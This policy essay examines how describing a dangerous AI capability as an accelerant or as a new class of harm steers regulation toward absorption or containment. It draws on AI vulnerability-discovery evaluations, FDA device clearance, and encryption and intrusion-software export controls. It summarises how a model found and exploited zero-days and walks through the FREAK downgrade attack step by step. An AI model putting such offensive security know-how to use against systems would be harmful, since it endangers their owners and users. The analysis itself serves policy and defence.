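# How Capability Framing Steers AI Regulation Toward Absorption or Containment

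## Two ways to describe a dangerous AI capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulators often have to decide what to do about a model that can help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computers or making a pathogen. They can absorb the new capability by handling it through the agencies, laws and defences that already exist for that harm, or they can contain it by limiting who may build, hold, export or use it.

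The choice between absorption and containment depends a good deal on how officials describe what the capability adds, an earlier step that gets less attention. This description is the capability framing. An accelerant framing treats the capability as making a known harm faster, cheaper or more common, and tends to lead to absorption. A new-class framing treats it as opening an unprecedented route to harm, and tends to lead to containment. The same choice comes up in medical device law, export controls and the rules on pathogen research, and lawyers had a version of the argument about the internet in the 1990s.

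### One capability, two rules

Finding unknown flaws in software is a convenient first case because the AI developer Anthropic has described it both ways at once. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws previously unknown to the software's developers) across every major operating system and web browser.

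Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the bug to crash a machine just by connecting to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. This description presents the capability as a drop in cost, since people have always searched for such bugs and can now do it cheaply. The paper compares this to the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers at first, but they are now a standard part of defence.

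Another bug, in the video software FFmpeg, supports a different description. It went unnoticed for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line about five million times. Carlini and colleagues see in its discovery a "qualitative difference" from older tools, and they call the model a "watershed moment for security". On this view, more spending on the old methods would not have produced the same result.

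On June 10, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, ordered federal agencies to fix their riskiest flaws first. CISA (2026) explained that AI may shorten the time defenders have between the release of a patch and an attack. Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). This is pure absorption because the directive keeps the existing remedy, patching, and speeds it up.

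Meta, which also develops AI models, starts from the other description. Like OpenAI, it publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces one of Meta's thresholds, which a model crosses if it can automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". CISA's answer is to patch faster, but that no longer works once a model crosses this threshold, so any safeguard has to apply to the model and its developer.

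Governments can also impose containment. Two days after CISA's directive, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models (Fortune, 2026). The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so outsiders could only infer the framing behind the order.

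### How a description becomes a rule

The description first settles the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge against which an analyst measures a capability's added risk. Marginal risk is whatever the capability adds beyond that baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the capability − baseline risk

Uplift, the related measure for people, is the improvement in what a person can do with AI compared with the baseline. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit (working attack code) and had one by morning, which suggests large uplift. Measuring it would require a comparison group working without the model.

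How much danger a new AI model adds depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical case, criminals using fuzzers and hired experts would find 100 usable flaws a year in some program, those using last year's AI models would find 400, and those using a new model would find 450. The new model adds 350 flaws compared with fuzzers and experts, but only 50 compared with last year's models. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who sees only the first will be much more worried than one who sees only the second.

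Analysts pick different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates each factor in an attack, such as ransomware against a smaller firm, first for a world with no significant use of AI and then for one in which all the attackers in the scenario use it fully. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares models whose parameters anyone can download with closed models or with older technology such as web search. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author call Mythos a "real but incremental step". They add that a long run of such steps can hide an enormous change, because models from five years ago could not have found the same flaws even if last year's could.

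An official with an accelerant framing sees AI as speeding up an existing threat, so the baseline is the current means of carrying out that threat, along with the defences against it. Under a new-class framing, there is no existing threat to speed up, so the baseline for that harm is close to zero and any demonstrated ability counts as added risk. The term "marginal risk" fits both framings. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), for example, applies it to threats that AI has "either introduced or amplified".

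The baseline then determines what evidence people ask for. If the harm is an old one, they naturally ask for a record of more attacks, faster attacks and actual victims. Kapoor and colleagues did this for automated vulnerability detection in February 2024. They noted that attackers already had fuzzers and similar tools, knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the job with open models, and judged the marginal risk low. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it assumed, as they stated, that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The Mythos results two years later cast real doubt on that assumption. They also conceded that their method covers known risks and misses "unknown unknowns", which is a serious gap because a harm with no precedent has no record.

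So people who suspect a new class of harm turn to laboratory tests and threat scenarios. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how many people were harmed, so anyone who insists on actual victims will consider it irrelevant.

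When the evidence is thin, the choice of framing depends on the default assumption. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two co-authors proposed a default in 2021, when the US standards agency NIST was starting work on a framework for AI risk. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) describes their "rebuttable presumption" that AI risks extend the risks of other technology until someone proves otherwise. Under that presumption, the accelerant framing applies whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

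The evidence a rule requires also determines when it can apply. A rule that needs a record of harm can take effect only after some harm has happened, while a rule that accepts test results can apply before a model's release. The older distinction between liability and risk regulation is similar. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* points out that harms that have not yet happened are a problem for traditional liability, whereas risk regulation can act on them in advance. It also treats the choice of risk regulation as a value judgement, since that choice presumes that people will build and use the technology.

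The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, spreads the burden across attackers, the owners of vulnerable systems, and AI developers. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who break into computers with AI, under existing fraud and computer-crime statutes. It gives system owners more work, partly through directives of the kind CISA issued eight days later. It also tells officials to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners.

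That last part is voluntary, and the order disclaims mandatory licensing. So a government can set a threshold for a new class of capability without making containment compulsory. These links are tendencies, and there are exceptions in the other direction too, since a big enough acceleration of an old harm might justify restrictions. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, recommends both support for automated defence and continued export controls on computing power.

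### Two ways to get it wrong

A capability can be either an accelerant or something new, and officials can either absorb or contain it, so there are four possible outcomes, two of which are errors.

| | The capability only speeds up a known harm | The capability creates a new kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials absorb it** | Sound: existing agencies and defences adapt | Wrongly absorbed: existing rules wait for a record of harm, and the first entry may be a disaster |
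| **Officials contain it** | Wrongly contained: defenders and researchers lose a useful tool, while attackers keep their other means | Sound: the restriction buys time or prevents the harm |

The table simplifies real cases. Officials rarely know which column applies when they have to act. The columns also describe capabilities, but regulators mostly deal with whole models.

Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to single out one dangerous ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. The Anthropic team worried most that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. IAPS, reading Anthropic's assessments, instead considers the discovery of unknown flaws the most significant advance. Perhaps discovery is the ability that speeds up existing work and exploitation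 is the new one, or the reverse. Either way, the same model has both abilities, and Anthropic did not train for them specifically. According to Carlini and colleagues, they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

A regulator therefore cannot easily restrict the new part and leave the rest alone. The Commerce Department's June order applied to foreign nationals, but to comply, Anthropic cut off all customers, including those with no interest in hacking. Wang and Barocas (2025) argue more generally in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that models with so many uses are poor targets for regulation, and they prefer rules aimed at uses and impacts.

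Some regulatory tools are useful whichever description turns out to be right. An outside audit can check how much better a model is than existing tools and whether it does something they cannot do at all. Incident reports give existing agencies the counts they need, and a harm with no precedent might well show up there first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI should be treated as a normal technology, but they consider better transparency helpful whichever view of AI is correct.

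Staged access, which means releasing a capability first to vetted users and later to others, also fits both framings. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. People who accept the fuzzer story will see this as a head start for defenders in their long contest with attackers, while those who accept the watershed story will see it as a restriction on a dangerous capability. Both groups can support the programme, but they may disagree when the time comes to widen access.

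### The law of the horse

Lawyers had this argument about the internet thirty years ago. At a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, said the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse". Plenty of cases concern horse sales, horse kicks or veterinary care, but he argued that students would do better to learn the general rules of contract and tort and apply them to horses than to take a course collecting those cases. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) treated the internet as an accelerant, though without using the word, because it made copying cheaper, as movable type and the photocopier had. Easterbrook allowed that this might call for more prosecutors, but "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". The 2026 executive order's instruction to prosecutors, which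 gives old statutes a new priority, takes a similar approach.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that behaviour is constrained not only by law but also by social norms, prices and the physical world, and that online, code takes the place of the physical world. Lessig's example is a ban on selling pornography to minors. The ban largely works in a shop, because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. It achieved much less online in the 1990s, because website operators could not see their visitors. Lessig did not claim that every specialised field deserves its own law, and the introduction says that the paper does not aim to defend the law of the horse as such. Nor was Lessig calling for containment, since a government might also respond by changing the code.

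The reply makes it hard to draw a clean line between a change of cost and a change of kind. Software security has also relied on the fact that few people had the skill to find and exploit serious flaws. If a model lowers the cost of that skill enough, a movement along Easterbrook's cost continuum could remove the constraint on which the existing rules depend.

Scholars and officials disagree about how to regulate AI. Wang and Barocas describe one camp that sees generative AI, which produces text, images and code, as a fundamentally new class of technology that needs new laws and institutions, and another that would adapt existing laws. When the concern is catastrophic misuse, the dispute is between resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand, repair and adapt to a harm whatever its source, and nonproliferation, which aims to restrict the capability to a few actors.

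## How medical device law tests whether a product is new

Since 1976, makers of medical devices in the United States have had to argue a version of Easterbrook's question. Before selling most moderate-risk products, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is close enough to something already on sale. If it succeeds, it can usually skip clinical trials. Otherwise, the law treats the product as new and the company must prove much more.

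Either way, the same agency regulates the product under the same statute. Device law is therefore a form of absorption, but it includes a formal test of whether the product is new. The result determines only how much evidence the maker must provide before the first sale, not who may hold the technology.

### Predicates and substantial equivalence

Congress sorted devices by risk into three classes, of which Class III is the strictest. Class I includes bandages, Class II includes many scanners, and Class III includes pacemakers and heart valves. A Class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. A device of a type that nobody sold before the 1976 law falls into Class III automatically, even if it looks fairly harmless.

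Most companies avoid the default through section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker names an earlier device as its predicate and argues that the new one has the same intended use. It must also show that the two devices use the same technology or, if they don't, that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. If FDA agrees, it finds the two devices "substantially equivalent" and clears the new one for sale.

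A company with no suitable predicate can ask for a De Novo classification, a route Congress added in 1997. It must show that general rules, plus any special controls FDA writes for that type of device, would keep the risk acceptable. FDA then places the device in Class I or II, and later applicants can use it as their predicate, so devices of that type no longer count as new.

The predicate works like the baseline in a marginal-risk calculation, and the applicant chooses it. The baseline also moves, because each cleared device can become the predicate for the next. Suppose each new hip implant in a chain has a five-year failure rate one percentage point higher than its predicate's, a difference that laboratory tests could easily miss. After nine such steps, a 4% failure rate would have risen to 13%, and no company would have had to compare the last implant with the first.

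### The DePuy hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, got its ASR XL artificial hip through 510(k) without a clinical trial. The implant's metal ball turned inside a shallow metal cup, and in some patients the two surfaces shed cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, traced the implant's ancestry through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because they failed too often.

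By the time DePuy recalled the ASR line in August 2010, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the devices worldwide. British registry data showed that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years. British guidance at the time accepted up to 10% over ten years. An internal company analysis from 2011, which came out in litigation, put the five-year failure rate at nearly 40%.

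This is a fair example of a wrongly absorbed product, but the chain of predicates was only part of the problem. Officials had already put metal-on-metal hips in the right class, Class III. But the 1976 law let older types of Class III device keep using the easier 510(k) route until FDA formally required full approval applications for them. FDA did not require them for these hips until 2016.

### Software with a predicate

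Most AI-enabled devices take the same route. The vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries on FDA's public list as of September 5, 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

Much of that share stems from the De Novo route, which authorizes new types of device that later 510(k) submissions can use as predicates. In 2018, FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the images. Two years later a competitor, EyeArt, won 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as its predicate. EyeArt's maker still ran a prospective trial, because the special controls for this type of device require clinical testing. A 510(k) clearance can therefore rest on solid evidence when FDA has required that evidence in writing.

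Software also changes after clearance. A company normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is awkward when developers want to retrain a model every few months. FDA therefore allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. Once FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new submission. A consultant quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) described this as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

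Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. When Congress did so in 2022, it added a useful restriction. A competitor may cite as a predicate only the version that FDA originally cleared, not one changed later under the plan. That limits the kind of drift seen in the hip implant's ancestry, at least for changes made under a plan.

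### What the recalls show

Many of these devices reached the market with little testing on patients. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for about half the devices they examined. For a quarter, they found an explicit statement that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

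Two groups have asked whether devices with thin evidence are recalled more often. A recall can be a software fix as well as a withdrawal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. About 43% of those events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general, though 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

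The second study, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and counted 43 with recalls. The raw figures point the same way:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

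The gap is much smaller after adjusting for other device features. Missing information was associated with a recall hazard 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect. Ren and colleagues still count this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio is above one. For a typical scanner-type device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without.

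Hardware made a much bigger difference. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, clearance year and type of manufacturer, but not for whether a device included hardware. Large public companies sell many of the big imaging machines, and in that study public companies accounted for 92% of recalls. Some of the apparent effect of missing validation may therefore come from selling complicated hardware. The two studies also draw on the same FDA list, so they do not independently confirm each other.

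None of this shows that the novelty test put devices in the wrong category. Nearly all the devices passed the same test, whether they had good clinical studies or none, so the test cannot explain why one group might have more recalls than the other. A critic would need to show that the recalled devices raised safety questions their predicates did not, or that similar devices did better after going through De Novo. Neither study showed either. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who found a somewhat higher hazard of recall among devices that FDA must review itself rather than leave to an accredited outside reviewer. They suggest that the devices in this group, which includes De Novo applicants, were riskier to begin with.

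The complaint that the testing was thin is better supported, and the law is partly the cause. A 510(k) applicant does not have to run a prospective human study unless FDA asks for one, so a finding that a product isn't new often means that nobody has to test it on patients. Whether a product is new and whether it needs testing are separate questions, because software that does a familiar job can still perform badly at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in its training data. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* adds that evidence gaps can pass down a chain of predicates, since a device may be cleared by comparison with one that also lacked a proper trial.

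Recalls are an imperfect measure. An algorithm that misses one tumour in twenty may never trigger a recall if nobody checks its results, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often.

### The case for the system

The main attraction of 510(k) is speed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. Those figures are old, but they suggest how much work it would take to put some 1,600 AI devices through full approval. Useful software would reach patients later, and small companies might not survive the wait. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and so has an interest here, warns that the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a firm before it sells anything.

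FDA also has relevant expertise. Radiology accounts for more than three quarters of AI-enabled devices, and the agency had specialists in medical imaging long before it had to judge neural networks. They know how a missed fracture can harm a patient and how to design a study of readers' accuracy, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. The recall record gives little cause for alarm, since Lee and colleagues estimate that about 92% of devices go five years without a recall. Absorption looks like the right choice for most image-reading software, but FDA should require stronger evidence than it has so far.

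### Generative AI

Generative AI is a harder test of the system. On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. FDA (2026) announced that these devices "may introduce unique risks" compared with traditional software and earlier AI devices, which is close to framing them as a new class. But FDA also states in the paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted by Innolitics), and most of the paper's proposals adapt tools the agency already has.

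Reviewers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to be practical, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The same problem presumably affects any comparison with a predicate device.

FDA's proposed solution borrows from how hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors, who also aren't tested on every possible patient. Reviewers would first look at a device's benchmark results, such as whether it recognises an emergency or can be persuaded to give advice outside its purpose. The device would then need clinical confirmation, which could range from a check on old patient records to a prospective study. Reviewers would assess the finished product, not the general-purpose model underneath.

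How much testing a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how bad a wrong answer could be. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, and advice on adjusting an insulin dose would rank high. This grid measures risk directly instead of comparing the product with an older one. It could fix the weakness in 510(k) described above, but Covington notes that FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Unlike the US, the EU also has a general AI statute that affects medical devices.

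The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority for what it describes. Its most consequential suggestion is that FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, doubts that it will be easy to achieve. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) observes that FDA has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The recall data give another reason for caution, because a fault that monitoring finds quickly still has to be fixed. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

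The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid in principle but warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. However, Innolitics reports that UpDoc, a patient follow-up tool with a language-model function, received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. The accounts may differ only over what counts as generative, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

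An FDA pilot programme lets some companies treat patients before seeking authorisation. Under the *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may choose not to enforce the premarket requirement for selected devices without potential for serious harm while their makers collect data for an eventual 510(k) or other application. Two of the first four participants use generative AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

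Other companies prefer to avoid FDA oversight. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most are sticking to uses such as administrative tools until the rules are clearer, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". General-purpose chatbots are also outside FDA's oversight, even though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used a model for mental health. The developers of these chatbots don't have to name a predicate or request a De Novo classification, because in FDA's terms they aren't selling a medical device.

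## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools

Export controls can be more restrictive than the FDA's novelty test, which determines how much evidence a company needs before it can sell a product. A government puts a technology on a list, and anyone who then sends it abroad without a licence risks prosecution. The United States listed encryption as a munition, and in 2013 a group of 41 countries agreed to list tools for breaking into computers. Governments later loosened both sets of rules, partly because the rules also restricted people who protect computers.

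### The NSA and the professors

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition in the United States at designing codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. The NSA accepted that they had done this without classified material. It still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

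In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society, warning that publishing papers on encryption might break arms-export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress anyone's research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Despite the letter, the IEEE held its symposium. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' papers for them on the advice of a university lawyer, who said Stanford would defend him in court but could not serve a jail sentence for him.

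Officials also used patent law to keep encryption inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order instead. Disclosing how the device worked could mean two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a furor, and officials lifted them in 1978.

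Inman seems to have next sought a law restricting cryptographic research, along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, but the idea had no chance in Congress, so the remaining option was cooperation. In 1980 a nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. Instead it proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, but authors would not have to make them. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, three of whose members the President's science adviser would choose.

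Davida, a member of the group, dissented. One objection was that a voluntary system could be the first step to a compulsory one.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982 and found security problems in two. The parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. That is a low rate, but it excludes papers that researchers chose not to submit. The NSA still worried that the review might miss a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough. Wallerstein also cautioned that cryptography was an unusual field, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the work. The review lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it broke down when the uses of cryptography multiplied.

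The agency's concern was reasonable, because some American code machines then in service dated from shortly after the Second World War, and published theory could shorten their useful life. But secrecy also harmed security, because banks and businesses were starting to depend on computers. A contractor's report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, objected that policy assumed a conflict between national security and civilian cryptography, when weak civilian systems might be a growing threat to security.

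### Forty-bit keys

The law was stricter for products. Encryption was on the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The rules also covered technical data. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that officials had applied this restriction to open scientific meetings inside the United States, because a talk with a foreigner in the audience might count as an export.

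In 1992 software companies and the US government agreed that companies could export products using either of two common ciphers after a quick review if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. A machine testing a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. It would need more than two years for a 56-bit key, the length in the government's civilian standard, and far longer than the age of the universe for a 128-bit key.

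The limit was based on the assumption that only governments had that kind of computing power. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit session from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

By then strong encryption was already abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Federal authorities spent about three years investigating whether this made Zimmermann an arms exporter, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without filing charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The controls didn't apply to books, so a reader overseas could legally buy a copy and scan the code into a computer.

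Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that this required a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing.

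The Clinton administration had been loosening its controls on encryption exports for some time. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one, and for two years it let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover keys. In January 2000 it let companies export mass-market encryption products with keys of any length after a one-time review, except to a few embargoed countries.

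Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, credit both court rulings and executive action for the rollback. Foreign competition probably mattered as much. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American export licensing could therefore do little to keep strong encryption from a determined foreign buyer, though it could still keep strong encryption out of the software most people used.

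### What the intelligence agencies gained

The NSA benefited from that last effect because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. For example, the 1996 export version of Lotus Notes, an email and office program, had 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of those bits so that the NSA could read them. The agency therefore had to search only 40 bits, while anyone else faced about 17 million times as much work. Users included the Swedish parliament and tax authority.

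Nobody outside the agencies can say how much useful intelligence came from export-grade products, but readable foreign messages in general were clearly very valuable. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that the CIA and its West German counterpart had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of code machines, and rigged its products. At times in the 1980s, those machines accounted for roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The NSA could read these messages because of sabotage, not export law, but their value explains why it wanted foreign governments to keep buying weak equipment.

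Inman's later account is less favourable to the controls. Foreign governments and companies adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than it expected. Stanford Magazine quotes his explanation: "You had a supply but no demand for it." If so, much of the benefit would have come without any restrictions. Inman now says the priority should have been getting good encryption to American companies quickly, citing the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet.

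The 1996 National Academies study, whose committee had more information on some of these arguments than the public did, recommended gradually relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. That seems a fair judgement for the time, because even a few years' delay can matter a lot to an intelligence agency.

### The flaws of 2015

The full damage from the 40-bit era took longer to appear. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s American websites had to support weak "export-grade" ciphers because foreign customers had browsers limited to weak encryption. After 2000 these options were no longer needed, but they did no visible harm, and many programmers and administrators left them in.

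In March 2015 researchers at the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK. It requires an attacker who can alter traffic between a browser and a website, for example on a public Wi-Fi network:

1. The browser asks for a normal, strong connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
2. The server still supports this, so it replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old rules allowed for this purpose.
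3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker works out the private key by factoring a 512-bit number, which took several hours and cost about $100 on rented computers.
5. The attacker can now read or change what passes between them.

Many servers also reused the same weak key for weeks, so cracking it once could expose many connections. The NSA's public website was among the vulnerable sites. Scans by the University of Michigan initially found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted connections.

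The Logjam attack followed in May. It exploited export-grade versions of the Diffie-Hellman method and did not need a faulty browser, because the weakness was in the protocol itself. After a week of calculations for one commonly used 512-bit prime, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, could break an individual connection in about a minute. At first, 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

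These figures measure exposure, not attacks, and the old export rules weren't the only cause. FREAK depended on bugs in software from Apple, Microsoft and others, and the industry had 15 years to delete the obsolete options. Still, neither attack would have worked in this form if the government had not asked for weak keys. The policy was meant to expose foreigners to American intelligence, but by 2015 it had left Americans vulnerable to anyone with $100 and a position on the network.

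### Intrusion software

In December 2013, while those ciphers were still in place, governments tried to control tools for "intrusion software" by adding them to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. The Arrangement is a group of countries that keeps common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, which each member writes into its own law.

The members were responding to real abuses. The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found the commercial spyware FinFisher in emails to Bahraini activists, and had linked the Italian company Hacking Team to spying on journalists and dissidents elsewhere. Although breaking into computers was an old crime, the market in which companies sold governments the ability to do it was fairly new.

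The definition of intrusion software covered software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control applied to systems for creating, delivering or operating such software, and to the technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, such as a detailed explanation of how an exploit works. The control did not cover the intrusion software itself, so people could still carry infected phones across borders.

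Security researchers objected that this definition described what code does and ignored why someone wrote it. Researchers often write an exploit to convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, argued that the techniques in the definition were also basic to defensive tools. Some antivirus programs, for instance, redirect the execution of other programs to watch them.

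The US Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 made matters worse by requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with none of the usual exceptions. It also set a presumption of refusal for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Google estimated that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some just to discuss flaws with its own foreign employees. Legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers won prizes for flaws that they then reported to manufacturers. Defenders raised the same complaint about the June 2026 order on AI models. More than a hundred executives said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

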